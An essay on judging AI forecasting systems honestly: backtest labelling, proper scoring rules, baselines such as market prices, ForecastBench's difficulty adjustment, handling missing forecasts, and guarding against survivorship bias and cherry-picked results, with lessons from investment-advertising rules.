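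### Faster live tests

Developers can get live results sooner by using questions that resolve quickly. Metaculus runs a contest called MiniBench with automatically generated questions of this kind, and about half of the bot makers Metaculus surveyed found MiniBench useful for improving their systems. Developers can also sample open prediction markets every night, as the AIA team did.

ForecastBench has a preliminary leaderboard for the same reason. The Forecasting Research Institute adds a system once at least 225 of the system's forecasts on dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission, compared with 50 days for the main board. Software generates these questions from public data using templates, such as whether a company's share price will be higher on a given date. In July 2026, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, up from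 one shortly before. The institute's analysis suggests that these early rankings are fairly stable.

The preliminary board leaves out ForecastBench's prediction-market questions, which more often need judgement about unusual events. Dataset questions suit AI systems because much of the work is looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened before. The comparison with humans also relies on superforecasters' predictions last collected in 2024. The institute estimates statistically how they would do on current questions, and warns that this method is becoming less reliable.

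Ten days is also too short to expose some large errors. Suppose a ceasefire has a 1% chance of collapsing each day, and an AI forecaster estimates the risk at 0.5%. The ceasefire's true chance of lasting ten days is 90%, and the forecaster's estimate is 95%. Over six months, the true chance is 16% and the estimate is 41%. The error adds about 0.002 to the forecaster's expected Brier score on the ten-day question and about 0.058 on the six-month one. Hundreds of ten-day questions might not reveal the error, but the error would badly mislead someone deciding whether to reopen a factory.

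Paleka and colleagues found that training cutoffs were moving closer to release dates, which leaves fewer months of events that a new model can't have seen and that a clean backtest can use. Tests run soon after release also measure a model while its knowledge is recent, but a customer may still be using it a year later.

### Labelling a backtest

A public record can include backtests if readers can't mistake them for live forecasts. I would use these rules.

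- Mark every forecast as live or backtested, and never combine the two in one score.
- Print the model's stated cutoff and its release date. If a question resolved between them, or within a few months of the cutoff, mark it as possibly leaked.
- Don't count an instruction to ignore later events as protection against leakage.
- Describe how the system searched and what stopped it from finding later pages. Report the share of questions that leaks affected as well as the share of search results.
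- Record who wrote the questions and when. Remove any that could only have resolved one way by the test date.
- List the questions the developer used for tuning, and report the score on the others separately.
- Show how far ahead the forecasts looked, so that nobody takes a ten-day score as evidence about next year.
- Once enough live forecasts have resolved, put their score first and keep the old backtest below it. Readers can then see how well the developer's backtests predict live results.

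## Choosing the score and the baseline

The hit rate of a set of resolved live forecasts, the share that fell on the right side of 50%, ignores how confident each forecast was. Suppose each of 100 companies has a 70% chance of reporting higher sales, and 70 of them do. If one AI forecaster said 51% for every company, another said 70% and a third said 99%, all three have a hit rate of 70%. A buyer who trusted the 99% forecasts would have expected 99 companies to report higher sales, but only 70 did.

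A perfect hit rate can also come from weak forecasts. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, describe a forecaster who says 51% for events that happen and 49% for events that don't. These forecasts are always on the right side of 50%, but few people could use them. Hit rates also depend heavily on the questions, which is why a rule that always predicted a rise in stocks outscored almost every market guru.

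### Proper scoring rules

A record keeper could instead award points equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so that an 80% forecast earns 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to rolling a six on a die, which has a one in six chance, or about 17%. An honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while 5% earns 0.80 and 0% earns 0.83, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

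A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, give the formal version. Write L(q, p) for the average penalty for saying p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if L(q, p) is never smaller than L(q, q), and strictly proper if every forecast other than q costs more. For the Brier score, the average penalty is

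q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. This matters as much for software as for people, because a developer who tunes a system to an improper score will end up with one that exaggerates, even if nobody intended it.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The table compares the two scores for an event that did not happen, with the sign of the log score reversed so that lower is better for both.

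| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

If the event doesn't happen, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.018 to the Brier score but 2.3 to the log score. If it does happen, the higher forecast improves the log score by 0.009.

The difference between the Brier score and the log score is easiest to see over many forecasts. Suppose 95 of 100 events happen, and one forecaster said 95% each time while another said 99%. Events failed to happen five times as often as the second forecaster predicted. The Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.0491, a gap few readers would notice. The log scores are 0.199 and 0.240, a gap of about a fifth. Someone who relies on an AI forecaster to rule out rare disasters should ask for the log score.

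The log score is also more sensitive to single errors. One forecast of 100% that misses makes the average infinitely bad, so Metaculus keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even with that limit, if the grader records one outcome the wrong way round, it can add 6.9 to the total. Over 100 questions, that raises the average by 0.069, about a third of the log score of the careful forecaster above. The Brier score is the better headline score for a public record because no single grading error can dominate a long record, and the log score can go beside it with its limits stated.

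### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolving power + question uncertainty

The record keeper calculates the parts from the same groups of forecasts as in a calibration check.

- Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all the forecasts.
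- Resolving power is the squared gap between how often the events in a group happened and how often events happened overall, averaged in the same way. It is large when a forecaster can separate likely events from unlikely ones.
- Question uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of all the events that happened. It is the same for everyone who answered those questions.

Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts, in which 40 of the events happened.

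| Forecast | Questions | Happened | Squared gap from the forecast | Squared gap from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 60 | 12 (20%) | 0 | 0.04 |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.04, or 0.016. The resolving power is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04, or 0.06, and the question uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.016 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.196.

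Users can correct calibration error themselves. Anyone who has seen this record can read the system's 90% as 70%, which cuts the score to 0.180. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) prove that a version of this correction works in real time. It replaces each new forecast with how often events happened in the past when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, the corrected forecasts beat the originals by at least the originals' calibration error, no matter how the events turn out. No such relabelling can add resolving power, so a buyer choosing between two systems should care more about resolving power than calibration.

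The split works best when the forecasts all concern the same kind of event. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that it doesn't carry over easily to mixed topics, different time spans or forecasts that people update. Suppose half the forecasts in a record are about whether a share price will rise this week, and half are about whether a government will fall this week. A forecaster who gives 50% for every share price and 1% for every government will show a lot of resolving power just for knowing that governments rarely fall. Record keepers can reduce this problem by splitting the score within each subject, if they have enough forecasts.

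### Why calibration alone proves little

Calibration alone doesn't show how much a forecaster knows. In Foster and Hart's example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones is badly calibrated, since it rains on every 75% day. But that forecaster's Brier score is 0.0625, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day.

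*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can even guarantee good calibration without knowing anything about the subject. It treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the events. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance and ruin the calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. A forecaster who chooses partly at random can stay well calibrated whatever the opponent does.

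One simple method works roughly like this.

1. Look through past forecasts for two neighbouring values, say 40% and 41%, such that rain came more often than stated after forecasts of 40% and less often than stated after forecasts of 41%. Unless some value is already exactly right, such a pair always exists, because it can't rain less than 0% of the time or more than 100%.
2. Pick one of the two values by lot and announce it.
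3. If it rains, the record at 40% would get worse and the record at 41% better. A dry day would do the reverse. With the right odds in the lottery, the two effects nearly cancel on average.

After enough days, the stated probabilities come close to the observed frequencies whatever the weather does, even though the forecaster uses only its own past record. Harder tests of calibration don't solve this. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the list of tests in advance can pass them all, even if the list is infinitely long.

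A perfect calibration chart doesn't show that an AI company's system has any forecasting skill. The chart needs to be published with the system's Brier score and a baseline score on the same questions.

Even proper scores can rank closely matched forecasters differently. On a set of questions where half of the events happen, a generalist might say 80% or 20% to every question and be perfectly calibrated. A specialist might know the answers to 30% of the questions, give those 100% or 0%, and say 50% to the rest. The generalist has the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.175), but the specialist has the better log score (0.485 against 0.500). Foster and Hart found the same kind of disagreement between the Brier score and another proper score, again with two perfectly calibrated forecasters.

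Both scores are valid. Foster and Hart point out that every decision under uncertainty has its own proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is what a person loses by acting on the forecast. An investor who bets only on near-certainties would prefer the specialist, and a shopkeeper who must order stock every week might prefer the generalist. The record keeper should pick the score before the outcomes are known, because afterwards each entrant may be able to find a score that favors them.

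### Scores on different questions

Here are the results of two invented bots that answered different questions.

| Bot | Brier score | Market's Brier score on the same questions | Lead over the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Only bot B has skill, although bot A's score looks far better. A buyer could have gotten better forecasts than bot A's by reading the market price for free.

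The difference comes from the questions. A forecaster who knows an event's true probability p and reports it has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is about 0.04 for a 4% event and 0.20 for a 28% event. Metaculus used this formula to defend its users, whose combined forecasts scored 0.207 on 64 questions about AI. Critics had called an earlier figure of 0.237, from a subset of the questions, "near chance". Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have an expected score worse than 0.207 on any question with a true probability between 30% and 70%. Someone who entered random numbers would average 0.33.

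*An IRT forecasting model* notes that forecasters can also choose their events. A developer could therefore improve a bot's score by entering it only for questions that are nearly settled.

The baseline should be a forecast the user could get for free. For an event with an actively traded prediction market, that is the market price when the AI made its forecast. For a recurring event, such as an election defeat for a sitting government, it is how often the event has happened before. For a published statistic, it may be a prediction that the next value will be about the same as the last one.

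Some record keepers divide the bot's score by the market's instead of subtracting one from the other. On that measure bot B is 10% better than the market, because 1 − 0.18/0.20 = 0.10, and bot A is 25% worse. Vaticinus Research, in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), prefers differences because the ratio is biased and unstable in small samples. If the market scores 0.01 on a handful of easy questions, one bad forecast can make a bot look hundreds of per cent worse than the market.

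### Metaculus's peer score

Many questions have no market price, so Metaculus uses the other entrants as the baseline. On each question, a forecaster's peer score is

100 × (ln p − average of ln p for all the other forecasters)

where p is the probability each person gave to what happened. Suppose three people gave an event 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happened. Their logarithms are −0.223, −0.511 and −0.916. The peer score of the person who said 80% is 100 × (−0.223 + 0.714), or 49. The other two score 6 and −55. The scores on any question always add up to zero.

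The peer score compares a forecaster's log score with other forecasters' on the same question. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. Metaculus recommends the peer score for comparing people who don't have time to answer the same questions. However, the score depends on who the other forecasters are: a mediocre bot will have a positive peer score in a weak field but could have a negative one against professionals. Anyone publishing peer scores therefore needs to say who the peers were.

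Metaculus averages each score over the whole time a question was open, so an early forecast counts for longer than a late one. If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only if the answer is "yes". Without the zeros, a forecaster could game the score by starting at nearly 100% and lowering the forecast as the deadline approached. Record keepers who score AI forecasts over time need a similar rule.

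### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Every two weeks, ForecastBench releases 250 market questions, taken from four forecasting sites, and 250 dataset questions. A dataset question can ask for up to eight forecasts with different deadlines, from a week to ten years ahead. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which had 1,000 questions, half of them about combinations of two events. The organisers made the list that long partly to prevent anyone from answering it by hand in the 24 hours allowed.

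Entrants who join a year apart answer different questions, so the institute takes the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome and subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty. For a market question, that estimate is the squared gap between the outcome and the market price on the day forecasts were due. If an entrant forecast 70%, the market price was 60% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, which is negative because the entrant's forecast was more accurate than the market price.

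Dataset questions have no market price. For these, the institute fits a statistical model in which each squared gap is the sum of a forecaster's general level and a question's difficulty:

squared gap = forecaster's level + question's difficulty + chance

If several systems answered two sets of questions and all did worse by about 0.05 on the second set, the model treats the second set as 0.05 harder. It then adjusts for that difficulty when scoring someone who answered only the second set.

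The institute converts the result to a scale on which higher is better. Kučinskas and colleagues call it the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the index, perfect forecasts earn 100, constant answers of 50% earn 50, and certainty in the wrong direction every time earns 0. To convert a difficulty-adjusted score to the index, the institute first adds back the average difficulty of all the questions. The superforecasters' Brier score on 57 market questions was 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty in August 2026, 0.0769, gives 0.0596, and the index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6. The leaderboard's overall score is the plain average of the market and dataset scores, so those 57 market questions count for as much as the 521 dataset questions.

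Taking the square root means that the index is not strictly proper. The institute first said it was, then withdrew the claim in March 2026 after two readers objected. For a single question, the index is the same scheme that encouraged exaggeration in the die example. Over hundreds of questions the distortion almost vanishes, and the institute takes the square root only after averaging, so the ranking is the same as with Brier scores.

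The institute tested its method in simulations where it knew each forecaster's true skill. The method's rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The institute designed both the method and the simulations, but the plain score's poor result is consistent with the example of bots A and B.

### What copying the market price earns

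For ForecastBench's market questions, the organisers record each market's price when they build the list, ten days before the deadline, and show it to the forecasters. This price is already a good forecast, and an entrant can submit it unchanged. An analyst writing as Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* what score this would get.

1. The market's price on the day forecasts are due has an adjusted score of exactly zero, because the method subtracts that price's squared gap from itself. The index is then 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.3.
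2. The price that forecasters saw was ten days older. On 3,175 resolved questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the newer one.
3. Adding that difference of 0.0076 to the average difficulty gives 0.0845, and the index becomes 70.9.

An entrant can score 70.9 on the leaderboard's market questions by submitting the market forecast it is given for each one. On 11 August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher than that. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above this baseline, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it. Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, accurately describes 50 on the index as an uninformed guess, but on market questions, copying the given forecast scores about 21 points higher.

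Most of the systems apparently made the price less accurate by changing it. The institute runs some models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus found that the typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, almost three points lower than if the models had left the price unchanged.

Dominus also ran a stricter test on 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters were shown, but the adjusted score uses the newer price from the due date. A forecaster who copied the older price would trail the newer one by 0.0076 on average, so some of the 442 may have matched the price they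 saw. The count of 204 doesn't have this problem.

The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* confirms that the difficulty of a market question is based on the market's Brier score and that the prices shown are typically ten days old. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 copied prices, returning the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. The institute noted that a model could cheat more effectively by looking up the current price. For that reason, it told Dominus that systems with search tools should be compared with the newer price.

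A forecast close to the market price isn't proof of copying, since a good forecaster will often agree with a good market. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

A buyer who already has the market price needs to know what a system adds to it, and the system's lead over the market doesn't fully measure that. Suppose the market price is 50% on every question. An overconfident bot forecasts 99% on half of the questions, of which 70% resolve yes, and 1% on the rest, of which 30% resolve yes. Its Brier score is 0.294, worse than the market's 0.25. But a buyer who learned to treat its 99% as 70% and its 1% as 30% would score 0.21 and beat the market.

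Vaticinus Research, which develops its own forecasting systems, measured this kind of contribution on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It first predicted outcomes from the market price alone, then added a model's forecasts and measured how much the log score improved. The average improvement for leading language models was about 0.001, and it didn't grow between 2024 and 2026. For 23 superforecasters it was about 0.09, but that figure comes from a single round in July 2024. Most of the AI results come from general models that ForecastBench's organizers run with standard prompts. Outside entries that do their own research did slightly better, though that finding is fragile.

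Metaculus reduces copying by hiding its users' combined forecast when a question opens. It can also give more weight to forecasts made during this hidden period. ForecastBench keeps a separate leaderboard for models that never saw the market price. An AI company that wants to show independent skill could log its forecast before fetching the price.

The ten-day gap also matters when the baseline is a price. If the record compares an AI forecaster's answer from today with last week's price, part of the forecaster's lead will come from having an extra week of news.

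### The human baseline from 2024

ForecastBench's superforecaster baseline comes from forecasts that about 40 people made in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Research on Good Judgment's own forecasters found that teams consistently beat individuals.

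Superforecasters raised similar complaints in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* and added that AI developers get several attempts while human forecasters had one.

GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters did not forecast any of the same questions. On dataset questions, the institute has to link them through other models that answered questions in both periods, and every link adds uncertainty. On market questions, it links them through market prices. A lead of 0.0173 over 2024 prices equals the same lead over today's prices only if the markets are about as accurate as they were. If prices have become more accurate, the superforecasters' lead would be harder to achieve now, so the comparison overstates their skill relative to the models', and it understates it if prices have become less accurate.

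Good Judgment also doubts that market questions need as much judgement as the institute says, because sports results or climate records would settle some of them. One asked whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. Good Judgment prefers a Financial Times test on interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanation for one forecast, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The test was a backtest, and this summary of it comes from Good Judgment.

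In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for the fall, along with new types of questions. Until its results replace the old ones, claims of parity on ForecastBench rest on the projection from 2024. Good Judgment argues that the results of another single round would also go out of date. It wants people and machines to forecast the same questions continuously, with updates, on an open dashboard.

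### Missing forecasts

A system that crashes or refuses to answer leaves a gap in the record, and the rule for filling that gap can affect its score more than skill does. If the record keeper averages only the forecasts that exist, entrants can improve their scores by skipping hard questions. A calibrated forecaster who gives 95% to one question and 50% to another has an expected average Brier score of 0.149, but can cut it to 0.048 by skipping the second question.

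Karger and colleagues described a rule for ForecastBench that filled missing market forecasts with the crowd's forecast on the due date and missing dataset forecasts with 50%. They acknowledged that some people might call the market rule "overly-generous", but they wanted to prevent entrants from gaining an advantage by copying the market websites. At the August 2026 level of difficulty, someone who left every market question blank would have scored 72.3 under that rule, and 239 of the 273 entries failed to beat that score.

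Dominus describes a tougher rule, under which models must answer at least 95% of the questions and the software enters 50% for any they skip. A skipped question scores about 0.17 worse than it would have with the market price. Skipping 5% of the market questions would worsen a system's average score by about 0.009, which is half the superforecasters' lead over the market.

Metaculus gives a peer score of zero for an unanswered question and ranks entrants by their total score. Entrants therefore gain by answering the questions on which they expect to beat the average and skipping the rest.

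When a forecast is missing, the fairest substitute in a public record is the baseline that the forecaster could have seen at the time, because the blank then scores no better or worse than the baseline. The record should also state the number of blanks, since customers who pay for answers will want to know how often they would get an error message instead.

### Why prizes for first place reward exaggeration

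A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best way to get a good average score, but not necessarily the best way to win a contest. Suppose 51 people forecast 20 independent events, and all of them know that each event has a 90% chance of happening. If everyone says 90%, they all tie, and each has about a 2% chance of winning a random draw.

Suppose one of them says 99% every time. That forecaster's expected Brier score worsens from 0.090 to 0.098, but they beat all 50 honest rivals if at most one of the 20 events fails to happen, which has a 39% chance. Under the log score, they win only if every event happens. The chance of that is 12%, still six times the chance they would have by forecasting honestly.

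In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen found this incentive in Metaculus tournaments, where only the top few places earned money. They also criticised the tournaments for discouraging people from sharing information, and Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, for using an improper scoring rule.

Metaculus changed its tournament scoring in March 2024. Each entrant's share of the prize money is now proportional to the square of their total peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions. Weak forecasters still have some incentive to gamble. Someone whose total is equally likely to be 100 or −100 has an even chance of a prize, while someone whose total is sure to be zero has the same expected total but wins nothing.

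An AI company that advertises first place in a tournament should say how many systems entered and how far its forecasts beat a baseline on the same questions.

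## Preventing survivorship bias and cherry-picking

Someone can produce a perfect forecasting record without knowing anything. They write to 1,024 people about whether the stock market will rise next week, predicting a rise to half of them and no rise to the other half. The next week they write only to the 512 who got the correct prediction, and split the predictions evenly again. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row. The sender was certain to end up with one such person, but that person may reason that a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so well, which would be true for a recipient picked in advance.

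Chance alone can produce a similar result, without any cheating. Suppose 100 people flip coins to make 50 yes-or-no calls each. Each person has a 1.64% chance of getting 33 or more right, but the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9836¹⁰⁰, or about 81%. A reader shown only that person's record would see at least 66% accuracy over 50 calls. If the same person flipped coins for another 50 calls, the most likely result would be 25 right.

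Survivorship bias is the distortion caused when failed forecasters drop out of the record. If 100 coin-flippers each make 50 forecasts and those with fewer than 25 right quit, about 56 remain, and they average 27.5 right, or 55%. To anyone who arrives later, the group seems to do better than chance, although none of its members has any skill. Cherry-picking means choosing which forecasts, periods or versions to show after seeing how they turned out. A company that owned all 100 coin-flippers and advertised only the best one would be cherry-picking.

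### Survival among newsletters and funds

Graham and Harvey's data had almost no survivorship bias, even though only 13 of the 237 newsletter strategies covered the whole period. The service that supplied the data added each newsletter on the day its first letter arrived and kept its full record after it closed.

The rule about starting dates matters as much as the one about deletion. If newsletters could have submitted their earlier results when they joined, those with good results would have been the most eager to do so. An AI leaderboard has the same problem if it lets a developer submit a year of past forecasts that nobody else recorded.

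At the time, even some recent studies of mutual funds included only funds that had survived for at least 22 years. Most estimates of how much survivorship bias inflates the average return of American mutual funds range from a few tenths of a percentage point to about 1.5 points a year, and they tend to be larger over longer periods. A bias of one point a year would have hidden two-thirds of the 1.5 points by which the portfolio of all newsletters trailed its benchmark.

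Survivorship bias can lower a group's average result as well as raise it. In one part of their study, Graham and Harvey needed to estimate each newsletter's taste for risk, so they kept only those that had made recommendations for more than four years, about the length of a business cycle. They warned that this rule could introduce survivorship bias. The average annual return after trading costs fell slightly, from 10.9% to 10.7%. The rule had removed many of the worst newsletters but also many of the best, probably because short records contain more extreme results in both directions. It also removed every newsletter that entered the data after January 1989, including those that were doing well. A record keeper who has dropped defunct forecasters from the data can't make this comparison, and so can't tell how large the bias is or which way it goes.

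### Private variants and silent retirements

The best evidence on cherry-picking among AI systems comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models on general requests rather than forecasts. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for tasks involving images. Google had ten. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories.

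To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the organisers they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Each identical copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap between them was ordinary luck. A company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without having a better model. If it had tested 27 identical copies, the best score would have been roughly 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions were probably not identical, so some of its gain from choosing among them would have been real improvement. Testing several versions and keeping the best is a normal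 part of development, but it is misleading to publish the same score that was used to choose the version.

Forecasting contests have the same weakness. With 27 coin-flipping bots, the chance that at least one gets 33 or more out of 50 forecasts right is about 36%. Such a lucky score would be less likely among versions of a single model, because they make many of the same forecasts.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had been "silently deprecated", meaning that the organisers had cut the rate at which visitors saw them almost to zero without telling the developers. The official list of retired models had only 47 names. About 64% of the silently retired models were available for anyone to download, which suggests that the retirements weren't spread evenly.

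Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard with its own downloadable models, and they disclose this in the paper. This is a reason for some caution about their complaints of unfair treatment. Their affiliation matters much less for the experiment with identical copies, which any company with access to private testing could repeat.

### Anonymous entries, start dates and profit stories

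A company can enter a contest under a code name, reveal itself if it does well, and stay anonymous if it doesn't. ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries, and its leaderboard remains complete because the losing entries stay on it. But a customer who looks up the company will find only its successes.

Developers can also choose when a record begins. Suppose a bot answers 200 questions in each quarter of a year. It trails the market's Brier score by 0.03 in the first quarter and 0.01 in the second, then beats it by 0.01 in the third and 0.02 in the fourth. Over the whole year, it trails the market by 0.0025. A chart that starts in July shows a lead of 0.015, and one that starts in October shows 0.02. The developer may have a good reason to start in July, such as a new model, but the earlier results should still appear under the old model's name.

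Profit stories leave out the most information. According to Alexander, Preseen is the company said to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. If bets are fair and there are no fees, no betting strategy has better than a 35 in 2,000,000 chance of doing this, or about 1 in 57,000. For luck alone to be a good explanation, something like 57,000 people would have had to try. Far fewer have probably run AI forecasters on Kalshi, so the story is some evidence of skill if it is accurate.

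Even so, it is weak evidence of what a customer should expect. Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again. The founder said no, because Kalshi has only so much easy money and his AI had already taken it. He also faces competition from people with similar systems. Alexander heard from another founder whose company was beating the stock market by 25%, but doesn't say over what period.

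Preseen's results on Metaculus are better evidence, because Metaculus ranks everyone who enters. They are also more mixed. The company's bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but was about 40th partway through the summer one. It also came first in a Metaculus tournament about financial markets, ahead of all the human entrants. An advertisement could truthfully mention the first and third places and leave out the 40th.

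### When the record keeper does the picking

An independent keeper can distort a record as badly as a company can by choosing which forecasts to grade. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" public predictions about AI. In early September 2026 it listed 11 predictions. Five had settled, and only one of those had come true, a prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

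A track record that includes only attention-getting predictions can make forecasters look less accurate than they are, because those predictions tend to be bold. Suppose a group of experts makes 90 cautious predictions, of which 72 come true, and 10 bold ones, of which 2 come true. The group is right 74% of the time, but a site that logs only the bold ones will report a hit rate of 20%.

Some predictions also become famous because they failed. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The site first logged this in June 2026, long after the deadline, when its owners already knew the outcome. They also chose to grade it by whether the number of radiologists fell, although Hinton's claim was about how well AI would perform. That number grew by 17.3% between 2014 and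 2023. A test of how accurately AI reads scans might have produced a different verdict.

The site publishes the grading rule for each prediction, keeps a dated history of changes to each entry, and excludes open predictions from the hit rate. These practices help readers check the grades, but they can't show which predictions the site never listed.

Keepers can avoid cherry-picking by choosing sources rather than individual predictions. For example, they could log every dated prediction in the yearly letters of ten named company heads, or every prediction in each edition of the State of AI Report. If they add a prediction after its outcome is known, they should label it as a late addition and leave its grade out of the main score.

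### What investment firms have to show

Investment firms have been picking their best results for much longer than AI companies, and two well-developed sets of rules exist to stop them. The Global Investment Performance Standards are voluntary, while the Marketing Rule is US law for investment advisers who have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC adopted the rule in December 2020, and it doesn't cover an AI company that only sells forecasts about elections or wars.

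The table shows rules from each that carry over to AI forecasters with little change. The voluntary rules come from CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) and rely on "composites", groups of accounts that a firm manages with the same strategy.

| Investment rule | Set by | Version for AI forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Put every fee-paying account that the firm controls into at least one composite | CFA Institute | Put every version that served customers or entered a contest into the developer's record |
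| Keep closed accounts in the composite's past results | CFA Institute | Keep a retired bot's forecasts in the developer's past averages |
| Don't apply a new definition of a composite to past results | CFA Institute | Don't redraw subject categories once the scores are in |
| Don't link real results to theoretical ones | CFA Institute | Don't join live forecasts to a backtest |
| Show similar portfolios too, unless leaving them out doesn't materially raise the result | SEC | Show similar bots too, under the same condition |
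| Show part of a portfolio only if the results of the whole are available | SEC | Show the score on elections only with the score on all questions |

CFA Institute also requires a firm to comply as a whole. A firm can't claim compliance for a single composite, or say that it complies "except for" something. Under the same principle, an AI company couldn't call its record complete if the record covered only its best bot.

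The SEC's rule covers statements that are true but misleading. In 1965 the SEC brought a case against the investment adviser Spear & Staff, whose advertisements told accurate stories about clients who had made a lot of money. The SEC argued that the stories together created "illusory hopes of immediate and substantial profit". An adviser today can't fix such an advertisement with a general disclaimer that results may not be typical. If an AI company advertised the Kalshi story, a fair version would include how many accounts the company had opened and what happened to the money in all of them.

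Advisers may still give examples, as long as they choose them fairly. The SEC suggests selecting investments by something other than performance, such as alphabetical order or size, and using the same method each time. An AI company that wants sample forecasts on its home page could show the ten that resolved most recently.

SEC staff guidance also addresses how much context an excerpt needs. In *Marketing Compliance* (2026), the staff accept an excerpt without after-fee results only if the total portfolio's results, before and after fees, are at least as prominent as the excerpt and cover at least the same period. The guidance has no legal force, but it is a good standard for AI companies. A company that advertises its accuracy on interest rates from March to June could print its accuracy on all its forecasts, in type of the same size, for a period that includes those months.

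The rules on reporting periods need more adjustment because few AI forecasters last even one year. The SEC requires most advertised results to cover one, five and ten years, with equal prominence for each, so that an adviser can't choose a flattering period. CFA Institute asks for at least five years, building up to ten. An AI forecaster's record could instead show results for the system's whole life and the latest complete quarter, with the developer's combined record over all versions beneath them. The periods should be the same for everyone so that no developer can choose its own.

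CFA Institute requires firms to show a suitable benchmark for every period unless none exists. It urged the SEC to require the same of advisers, but the SEC left the choice to advisers. The SEC did warn that advertising a positive return may be misleading if a comparable index did much better. CFA Institute's rule suits AI forecasters better, because a Brier score means little without a baseline.

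Neither set of rules fully covers private testing. CFA Institute requires firms to include accounts that pay fees but lets them leave out the rest. A firm could therefore try ten strategies with its own money and offer clients only the one that did best. The SEC counts a firm's own account as a portfolio but lets the firm leave out portfolios that aren't similar to the service it is advertising, so the firm could omit the nine failed strategies if they were different enough from the winner. Meta's 27 private versions raise the same problem, so AI records need an additional rule.

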